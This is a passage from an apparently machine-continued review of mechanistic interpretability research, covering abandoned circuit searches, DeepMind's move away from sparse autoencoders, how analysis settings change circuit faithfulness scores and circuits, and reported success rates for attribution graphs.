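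Tan's reasons for leaving weaken the inference further. He lists a lack of good mentorship and collaborators, poor self-management and "mediocre research taste", and says the biggest problem was motivation. He was interested in models' goals and beliefs, and didn't enjoy working on basic methods. He says his own findings did little to shape his views on specific questions, although he came away thinking that models are messier inside than current theories allow. In the discussion under *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he agreed with a commenter that the crux was how soon powerful AI would arrive, since interpretability might not be ready in time. That is a sensible reason to change fields, but it isn't evidence about whether Gemma-2b has a readable refusal circuit.

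Tan also argued that if the methods worked well, researchers should already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with about 7 billion parameters, but that IOI was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found. The lack of such circuits is better evidence than his own search because it draws on many people's work. But Tan undercounted the attempts. He said he had seen only one paper that claimed to find a circuit in a model that large, but Lieberum and colleagues had published on Chinchilla the year before, and Nikankin and colleagues had also published their work on arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B by then. Neither group found a complete and tidy mechanism, so his disappointment may still be fair.

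### A direction that did nothing

BorisTheBrave's multiplication project had a more specific hypothesis. Since log(ab) = log(a) + log(b), a model that can add could multiply by adding logarithms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had found that early layers represent the numbers from 1 to 360 by size along a line and by angle around several circles. BorisTheBrave adapted its code to look for the same structure in the logarithms.

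*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* reports that he found one direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of the number. It accounted for enough of the variation between numbers that he considered the evidence fairly strong. But he found no circles, and ablating the direction had no significant effect.

The model may use the direction for something else, such as roughly estimating a number's size. It may also use the direction for multiplication but have a backup, as GPT-2 small does for its Name Movers. The ablation alone can't show which explanation is right, especially without knowing how small an effect it could have detected.

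BorisTheBrave had other reasons, though, to doubt that models multiply by adding logarithms. Logarithms and exponentials are hard to compute with the simple units these networks use. The addition method relies on the answer fitting in a single token, and products are often too large for that. A circle that repeats every ten numbers is useful for tracking the last digit, for example, but logarithms have no comparable cycle. These reasons and the failed ablation make a decent case against the hypothesis. They don't suggest that multiplication has no readable circuit, because he only looked for this one.

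Another project in the same post ended for less clear reasons. He tried ITDA, a variant of the SAE that takes much less compute to train, and made a change that improved its reconstruction loss by 10%. He stopped because he wasn't convinced the features were good enough to justify more time, "particularly as I had several other things on". It is hard to say how much of that decision was about ITDA.

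A pseudonymous researcher, bigsnarfdude (2026), ran into the logarithm problem while studying other behaviours and had a better test for it. In a review of six months of solo work, the researcher describes two directions in a 13-billion-parameter model that separated prompts by how they appealed to authority. These seemed to show that a late stage of training had moved an "authority circuit" from one layer to another. But the effect of ablating one direction fell below the threshold for success, and ablating the other had no more effect than ablating random directions.

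The same procedure did find an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, where ablating a direction linked to evaluations lowered the probability of complying with requests framed as emergencies by 0.11. The effects of random directions had a standard deviation of only 0.001. So the procedure can detect a direction that matters, at least in that model, which makes the failure on authority more informative. bigsnarfdude withdrew the claim about the circuit but continued the project. It is easier to learn from a claim dropped because of a specific test than from a whole line of work dropped for five reasons at once.

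### "Is" or "was"

Redwood Research, which produced the IOI paper and causal scrubbing, moved away from interpretability after 2022. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss why and describe a circuit search that Greenblatt never published.

Greenblatt wanted to know how very small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this task because it accounted for a relatively large part of the models' loss, whereas most circuit researchers pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms. The first-order terms describe how each earlier word affects the prediction by itself, the second-order terms describe how pairs of words affect it, and so on. He then read a lot of web text to see what each term was responding to.

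The researcher found a huge number of small rules. Some words made "is" more likely, capital letters changed how much attention a word received, and other terms partly cancelled these effects. He could list individual rules, but he saw no way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another machine learning model.

Greenblatt's account comes closer to supporting the inference than anything in Tan's post. He was looking for the whole explanation, put in a lot of effort, and chose a target that didn't favour an easy answer. But he gave the account from memory, years later, with no figures for how much of the behaviour he explained. He got furthest on models with an unusual architecture that made the sums easier to write out. He also says his methods were computationally crude and may not have described the models at the right level, and that he did many things that were "kind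 of dumb". Someone else might have found a shorter description of the same models.

His experience does support a warning that published circuits can make a model seem simpler than it is. An intervention can show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without showing how much of the behaviour it explains. The rest may come from many small mechanisms, which readers won't see if a researcher reports only the clearest one.

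Redwood's decision to stop had several causes. Causal scrubbing had given unimpressive scores to explanations the team had thought were good, and Shlegeris says this shook them. The mess Greenblatt described was another reason to stop. But Shlegeris also thinks Redwood had chosen interpretability for a poor reason, which was that he liked mathematical concepts. He thinks the group was better at working out what to do about AI risk when time and resources are short. Greenblatt attributes many of the team's mistakes to inexperience, including not knowing when to give up. Both now think Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all. The scrubbing scores are evidence about particular circuits that anyone can check, and the decision to stop adds little to that evidence.

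### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

The best-known case of stopping involves a tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting when a user wants something harmful.

The researchers trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma chat model's activations for 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. To make the test harder, they added jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They also added harmless requests disguised as harmful ones, such as asking the model only to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

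An ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the activations, was almost perfect. It scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on a measure where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The team had expected probes restricted to a few SAE features to cope better with new prompts, because such a probe would have less room to pick up on accidental patterns. They found the opposite:

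- A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training prompts.
- A probe that used about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one on the original activations, so the SAE was losing relevant information.

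The extra training was a fair attempt to give SAEs their best chance, and the improvement fits Tan's experience with base-model SAEs. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, though. The team had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE.

Marks, who had co-developed sparse feature circuits, disputed what the experiment showed. He thought even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and a negative result would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Smith and colleagues had conceded part of this, saying that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which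 case a good SAE would fail too.

A team member replied to Marks that the decision had never rested on this experiment alone. Attempts at other tasks had also failed, SAEs had known defects such as missing features, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to exploration. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which shared two authors with the team's post. They found that SAEs looked promising for tasks such as spotting flaws in a dataset, but simpler methods then did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this happening repeatedly to researchers who "really wanted SAEs to win".

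This decision is well documented by the standards above. The team described its methods, tried SAEs again, and explained why it changed its mind. But none of its tests involved searching for a circuit. The results make it more likely that an SAE-based circuit search will miss things, so the failure of such a search is weaker evidence that no circuit exists.

### How the decision was reported

Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not think SAEs were useless and were not committing to abandoning them. They planned to work on other interpretability problems, including how fine-tuning changes a model and how "thinking" models reason.

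Two months later, the online magazine AI Frontiers published a critique of the field whose opening sentence exists in two versions. In the newsletter version of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The version on the magazine's website (AI Frontiers, 2025) correctly limits this to SAEs, the researchers' "leading approach". The newsletter also gives the narrower account later, where it discusses SAEs, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would think that a leading laboratory had given up on the field.

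The broader claim became more accurate in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving specific safety problems with whatever method works. The team said it was disappointed with progress toward complete reverse-engineering, including its own, but couldn't rule out that more time and investment would achieve it. It also thought it had wasted much of 2024 improving technical scores for SAEs that didn't show whether SAEs were useful. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to a case at Anthropic where subtracting a direction from a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

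Google DeepMind also recommended that researchers set a time limit on exploratory work, then look for a concrete task that would test what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length will vary from person to person. This rule is probably a good way to avoid spending months on a dead end, but it will also produce many abandoned projects that provide almost no evidence about whether a circuit exists. Two weeks is a short search, and a lack of suitable tasks is not a finding about the model. Even after months of work on factual recall, Nanda and colleagues had not ruled out an explanation.

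*The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview from Astral Codex Ten, describes the wider change as researchers giving up on "One True Technique" and starting over. That is more accurate than saying researchers left the field altogether, though Tan and Redwood did leave.

### The failures people write up

All of these accounts come from people who had something to report. BorisTheBrave said he included only projects that "still have something to say", and each came with code and a short write-up. Greenblatt's search became public only because he and Shlegeris happened to record a four-hour conversation about Redwood's history.

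This selection makes dropped projects look more informative than they usually are. Researchers have more to report after months of careful work that found nothing than after a week of work that they gave up because of a bug. The careful search is some evidence about the model, while the project dropped because of a bug is none. If we judge unreported failures by the reported ones, we'll overestimate the care and effort that went into them.

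A commenter on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* hesitated to call any of the projects failures, because having code and a write-up for each was "further than most failed projects get". They had looked for obvious blunders and bad decisions, which newcomers to the field tend to repeat, but hadn't really found any. They were more curious about the projects that had been dropped earlier.

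## How analysis choices can hide a failure

A failure can be hidden during a project when someone changes a setting and the result improves. Readers then see only the version that worked. The researchers may not think of the earlier result as a negative one either, whereas people who drop a project know that it didn't work.

Seth and colleagues attributed ACDC's low score on IOI to their own rule about circuit size. They were probably right, but someone who got the same score on an unstudied behaviour could give the same explanation, relax the rule, and keep trying until the score improved, which could hide a real failure. Someone who got a high score the first time would have less reason to question the rule.

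Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible settings. It can make a failed circuit look successful even when each choice is reasonable and no one is dishonest. Suppose a useless circuit has a 20% chance of passing any one analysis. If researchers try five independent analyses and report the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real analyses of the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but readers can't correct for the effect unless they know how many analyses the researchers tried.

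### Settings that change the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues gave an early warning that analysis choices can hide a failure. They looked at how seven earlier studies, including the IOI paper and *Fact Finding*, had tested their circuits, and found that no two had used the same method. They then scored the published IOI circuit in different ways without changing it.

| Choice | Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
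|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Token positions | Every position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Reference prompts | More prompts in the average | Higher |
| Word order | Repeated name first ("John and Mary... John") instead of second | Higher |
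| Order of calculation | A percentage for each prompt, then the average | Higher |

The published score was 87%, but some combinations scored below 0% and others above 100%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does. The test that ablates connections at specific positions is the closest to the IOI paper's own hypothesis, and its median score was well above 100%.

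The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average before or after calculating percentages, can change the result a lot. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%.

The number of reference prompts matters too. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% by averaging over only about four prompts. They suspect that such a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over more prompts only removes information.

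The circuit for recalling athletes' sports did even worse under some settings. When the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never named the right sport, although guessing would be right a third of the time. It did far better with mean ablation, because the average doesn't push the model towards any one wrong sport. Miller and colleagues did not criticize Nanda and colleagues for this result, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate the lookup and had not claimed to find the full circuit. But a team that had run only the different-sport test might have abandoned a correct location.

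A mismatch between settings can also make a working method look broken. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and none of the three fully recovered the correct circuit. Their reference circuits assumed zero ablation, but their searches replaced activations with ones from other prompts. In one of these models, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the connection is needed, whereas swapping in an activation from another prompt preserves it, so the connection can be removed. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the searches and the reference circuits, and had all three methods ablate connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

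Neither answer key is wrong, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name. An average over IOI prompts suits one who wants only the mechanism that chooses between the names. The term "mean ablation" is incomplete unless it also specifies the dataset used for the average. In the discussion of their post, Miller and colleagues agreed with a reader that an average over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation for including the mechanism that makes the model output a name.

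### Settings that change the circuit

Similar choices also affect which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, and found that it varied a lot between prompts. A search averages these effects over its sample, then keeps the connections whose average is above a cut-off. Small changes in the averages can therefore move many connections in or out of the circuit.

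On the year-comparison task, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once, including the ablation, the averaging, and the pruning rule, and got many different circuits. No method was consistently more stable than the others. They recommend repeating each search on resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes.

Some of this variation comes from the method and some from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a way of scoring connections that gave equally or more consistent circuits on new prompts from the same source, but rewording the prompts changed the circuit. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped a lot but shared almost nothing with those in the other group.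 *Certified Circuits*, a paper on guaranteeing stability, likewise reports that swapping equivalent examples can substantially change a circuit.

Wu and colleagues are less worried about the extreme scores that circuits get on individual prompts, which reached tens of thousands of percent in Miller and colleagues' tests. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, so when the model's effect is small, even a small difference between the two can produce a misleadingly large score. For example, if the model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit scores 500%.

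### One task analysed 15,840 ways

A multiverse analysis runs a study under every combination of defensible settings and reports all the results. The idea comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in 2011 that undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied multiverse analysis to IOI in GPT-2 small to find out whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For circuits to serve that purpose, two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool should reach compatible conclusions.

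Mahale preregistered the analysis and took every option from published software. Mahale varied seven settings: the search objective (what the search tries to preserve), the ablation, the method for making matched prompts, the metric, the threshold for an acceptable circuit, the prompt format, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Searches with one of the seven objectives crashed every time. The other six objectives gave 1,320 searches, and judging each search with four metrics and three thresholds gave 15,840 specifications.

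In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The rate depended heavily on the metric:

| Metric | Specifications with no acceptable circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually means how much performance falls when the circuit is removed, and sufficiency means how much performance remains when only the circuit is left. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's. The searches were the same for all four metrics. A researcher who started with sufficiency would usually have found no circuit, but would almost always have found one after switching to comprehensiveness.

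The other 7,561 specifications each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each one into a short claim about whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two different specifications give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that give claim c, and the fraction is the share of pairs of specifications that agree. If ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims, the sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 and N(N − 1) is 10×9 = 90. The flip rate is 1 − 28/90, so about 69% of pairs disagree.

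In Mahale's study, 73.2% of pairs of specifications led to different claims. With nine possible claims, the highest possible rate is about 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. The circuits also had little in common. In the median pair, only 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

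Mahale calls the two most common claims contradictory, but they conflict partly because the circuits differ in size. Most of the "early" claims came from very large circuits, and every circuit with 5,000 or more edges was described as early and distributed. A small circuit might keep only the late heads that write the answer, while a large one also includes the earlier layers that feed them. Both claims could then be fair descriptions of different amounts of the same computation. An auditor who read only one of them would still be misled about where the computation happens.

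### What fixing the settings achieves

If one setting caused most of the disagreement, researchers could agree on a standard for it. Mahale tested whether one did by comparing only specifications that matched on a given setting.

| Setting held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Matched prompts | 70.9% |
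| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Circuit size mattered more than any of these. It isn't on the list because researchers in this study didn't set it directly, but through the threshold and the other settings. When Mahale removed size from the wording of the claims and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible, much lower than 73.2% but above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

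This average combines two different groups. At each size up to 2,000 edges, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed, while none disagreed at 5,000 or 10,000 edges. The instability was therefore in the small circuits that a person might hope to read.

A circuit search would be worthless if its results disagreed as often as random circuits do. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%, so the searches do find something about the model, but not enough to produce consistent claims. Without that restriction, the real circuits look worse than random, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random circuits of matching sizes. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so it always gets the same claim.

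The 73.2% flip rate doesn't estimate how often two working researchers would disagree, because Mahale's grid weights every combination of settings equally, whereas researchers use some much more than others. Failure rates were also uneven, so about half of the surviving circuits were judged by comprehensiveness, a metric that rejects almost nothing. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between size labels changed, so those labels are not the main problem.

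A more serious limit is that the study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a smaller version on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out. Circuits in larger models can differ in more components, but that might not make them differ more on broad descriptions such as "late layers".

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Two circuits with few edges in common might still do the same computation. Models often have backup components, and a search that removes one edge at a time may keep either of two routes to the same result. Much of the difference between the circuits would then come from which route the search kept. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* warned in 2024 that overlap is a poor way to compare circuits. It found two methods whose circuits both overlapped well with published ones but differed in faithfulness.

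In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C" with D. They divided tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

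The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, for example, those for rare tokens were consistently bigger. But two runs on the same frequency band also gave quite different circuits. In the largest model, the average overlap was 39% within a band and 37% between bands.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges unique to one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added one band's unique edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the same band and 73 on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over to the other bands. The figure was 81% to 93% in the two smallest models and 94% to 96% in the other two. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions reproduced almost all of the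 circuits' performance.

To check that this test could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or use a table it had memorised. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Edges unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test can distinguish mechanisms at least when they are this different.

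### The reply from Explanation Multiplicity

Mahale replied to this objection by checking whether the IOI circuits got the same prompts right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Two circuits will often agree by chance. For example, if each is right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still agree on 82% of prompts (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so they do not seem to be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

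The same correction weakens Makou and colleagues' finding that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. Those circuits were right about 88–96% of the time on their own bands, so pairs with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79–92%. The agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes. The better evidence is that the unique edges helped every band, and that swapping the model's internal state between bands almost always transferred the answer too.

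Mahale's reply also has a weakness, because many of the circuits could not do the task. The smallest were right on only about 51% of prompts, which is about what guessing between the two names would give. Near-zero agreement between two circuits that perform at chance doesn't show that they contain different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues used a single search method and one threshold per model, and their circuits for the four larger models all recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

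The two results are therefore compatible. Good circuits from one method can differ in many edges and still perform the same function, while changing every setting at once can produce circuits that perform different functions or none. We don't yet know how much of the disagreement Mahale reports would remain if we compared only the circuits that perform IOI well.

The performance of Makou and colleagues' circuits also depended on the analysis settings. In the three larger models, it fell to near chance under zero ablation, so a team that used that method might have reported a failure. Many studies use a more lenient setting that keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. This raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the edges common to all five conditions.

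### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that faithfulness scores often rank circuits incorrectly. A researcher who tries several settings therefore can't rely on the score alone to choose which circuit to report.

They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither had an advantage from being bigger. For each circuit, they calculated faithfulness on one set of prompts using KL divergence. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for the year task, a correct answer. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

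On four tasks in ordinary trained language models, including IOI, the team compared circuits produced by the same search method. Depending on the method, they misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when both measurements used activations from other prompts. These errors lowered performance by one or two percentage points on average, and by much more with other ablations. In another experiment, the team altered the published year-comparison circuit by replacing randomly chosen edges with edges from outside the circuit. Zero ablation misranked 53% of the pairs of altered circuits, and in those pairs the circuit it ranked higher performed about 26 points worse on average.

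Switching from KL divergence to logit difference or probability difference did not solve the problem. These metrics misranked about as many pairs of circuits, and sometimes all three rated the worse circuit as better. Good scores on several metrics are therefore stronger evidence than a good score on one, but the metrics can all be wrong in the same way.

Geng and colleagues blame ablation for the misrankings. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's answers. To test this, the team restored some of the model's original signals around each circuit in 100 misranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, but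 counted a correction only if it also worked on new prompts.

The standard for judging which circuit is better has limits. A circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different route, so matching answers doesn't prove it has the right mechanism. The standard also uses ablation. A tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer, so some misranking is bound to occur when one measure uses probabilities and the other uses only the final answer. The larger losses are harder to explain this way.

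### What a single circuit can support

A reported circuit is evidence that one part of the model reproduces a given share of the behaviour under a particular ablation, metric and set of prompts. It doesn't establish that this is the only such part, that the components left out are irrelevant, or that the behaviour happens mainly in the circuit's layers.

Claims about individual components can be stronger if they have support that doesn't depend on the whole circuit's score. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether the Name Movers in the IOI circuit copy names in general. A list of edges from an automated search has no such support until someone tests what the edges do.

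Repeating the search helps separate stable edges from accidental ones. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, so repetition is practical for small models. But repeating the search with the same settings can't show whether the result depends on those settings. Researchers also need to vary the ablation and metric, and report the analyses in which the circuit failed.

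A single failed search is weak evidence for the same reason. Only 48% of Mahale's specifications returned an acceptable circuit for IOI, the behaviour with the best-known circuit. If we treat that as the chance of detecting a circuit that exists, one failure under a randomly chosen specification would lower a 50% belief that a circuit exists only to 34%. The drop may be even smaller, because some of the circuits counted as acceptable could not do the task.

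## Counting every prompt tried

Trying another prompt is an even easier way to turn a failure into a success than changing the analysis settings. A researcher who draws an attribution graph, can't read it and moves on to the next prompt may never think of the first graph as a result. The published example may be accurate, but readers can't tell how many prompts the researcher tried before finding it.

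To know how often a method works, they need the denominator, the number of attempts against which to count the successes. There are denominators at three levels:

- **Prompts:** of all the prompts on which the researchers ran the method, how many gave an explanation?
- **Tasks:** of all the behaviours they tried to explain, how many gave a circuit? Researchers often pick behaviours that look easy, as the IOI team did.
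- **Projects:** of all the searches that people started, how many led to a publication?

A high success rate on one task can hide a low rate across all the tasks tried. If a method explains 90% of prompts on one task and none on nine others, and each task has the same number of prompts, it explains 9% overall.

Suppose two teams each publish twelve good graphs. The first team tried twelve prompts and the second tried 48. Their papers could look identical, although one method worked every time and the other worked a quarter of the time. For n randomly chosen prompts and an observed success rate p, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (Wilson's) is

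[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

This gives 76% to 100% for the first team and 15% to 39% for the second. If the second team leaves out its 36 failures, readers will credit its method with the first team's success rate.

The formula assumes the team drew its prompts at random from some larger set, such as sentences from Wikipedia. If the team picked prompts it expected to work, the interval gives no information about other prompts.

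### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues reported the best-known success rate for circuit tracing, after drawing attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that the examples in their paper were successes, and a sample biased by the limits of their tools.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents its examples as existence proofs, which don't require a count of every prompt tried. One well-tested graph of Claude choosing a rhyme in advance is enough to show that it sometimes does so. The paper also gives a rough count of how often this happens, reporting features for the planned word in about half the poems examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

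The paper lists the cases in which the method fails:

| Prompt or question | Why the graph doesn't help |
|---|---|
| Reasoning with no single decisive token | Each graph explains only one output token |
| Prompts of more than about 100 tokens | The team had not scaled the method that far, and longer prompts can give more complicated graphs |
| Long chains of internal steps | Tracing loses information at each step, and the errors compound |
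| Obscure names or disguised wording | The transcoder is less likely to have the right features, so error nodes dominate |
| Why the model did *not* do something | The graph shows only active features |
| An answer copied from earlier in the prompt | The graph shows only a direct edge from the earlier word to the output |

Ameisen and colleagues published some of the failed graphs. One prompt mentioned Aunt Sally and ended with a second "Aunt", leaving Claude to supply the name. The graph shows that Claude wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that word. Older methods could already explain this kind of copying in two-layer models. In another prompt, Claude picked option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, but the graph doesn't show how it identified B as the right answer. A third prompt was a malware request containing words with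 scrambled letters. Almost every node on those words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered Claude's refusal.

The first two were failures of the method, because a better method later made progress on the same prompts. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention. They found that the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names, and specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the input to those heads, Claude answered with generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. The failed graphs became test cases for the next method, which is a practical reason to publish them. But Kamath and colleagues gave no new overall success rate, so we don't know how much the extension improved on the earlier rate of one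 in four.

The original figure is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues said that it was difficult to quantify precisely, and they didn't give the number of prompts, how they chose them, or a rule for what counted as insight. A quarter could mean 12 of 48 prompts or 250 of 1,000, and the interval for the larger sample would be 22% to 28%. The companion paper gives a better-defined rate, reporting that the transcoder version of the team's test model matched the original 50% of the time. The team sampled prompts at random from a public dataset and kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones, so another team could repeat the measurement. Matches are easier to measure than insight, though, because a computer can check whether two tokens match, while a person has to judge whether a graph is insightful.

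Even an exact figure would combine two unknowns, the share of prompts that have a readable mechanism and the share of those mechanisms that the graphs reveal. A figure of one quarter could mean that every prompt has a readable mechanism and the graphs reveal a quarter of them, or that half the prompts have one and the graphs reveal half. In either case the graphs miss many readable mechanisms, so an unhelpful graph is weak evidence that there was nothing to read. Lindsey and colleagues similarly wrote that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed the problem.

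### Success rates since then

Two studies from 2026 give fuller counts and show how much the rate depends on the prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to sort a graph's features into named groups, which is the slowest part of the work. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, 50 with a US state as the middle step and 50 with a country. The program found a group for the middle step in 97 of the 100.

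They also examined the three failures. In two, the program that reads the graphs had overlooked suitable features. In the third, the graph contained none. The figure of 97% alone would not have shown which failures came from the program and which from the graph.

The capitals task was already one of the best-studied successes of circuit tracing. Patel and colleagues then turned to ordinary text and drew graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets chosen to avoid predictable next words. A second language model rated the graphs and selected ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active on a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", before any mention of water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

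The success rate here is unknown because only the ten that the second model rated best were reviewed, and nobody looked at the other 990. Reviewing a random 50 of those would have given a rough estimate. Patel and colleagues didn't need one, since they were only showing that such a search is possible, but a reader could easily mistake 2 in 10 or 2 in 1,000 for the success rate.

The other study started from a model's mistakes. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected tasks that small language models had failed and asked why the model preferred a wrong token to a better one. Their method takes the difference between the two tokens' scores and traces it back to the words of the prompt and the model's internal states. Before using it, they had to find the first token at which the answer went wrong. They also needed a replacement token that put the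 model back on course, and the model had to have clearly preferred the wrong one. Most failures did not qualify:

| Type of task | Failures collected | Share they could analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Coding | 270 | 19.6% |

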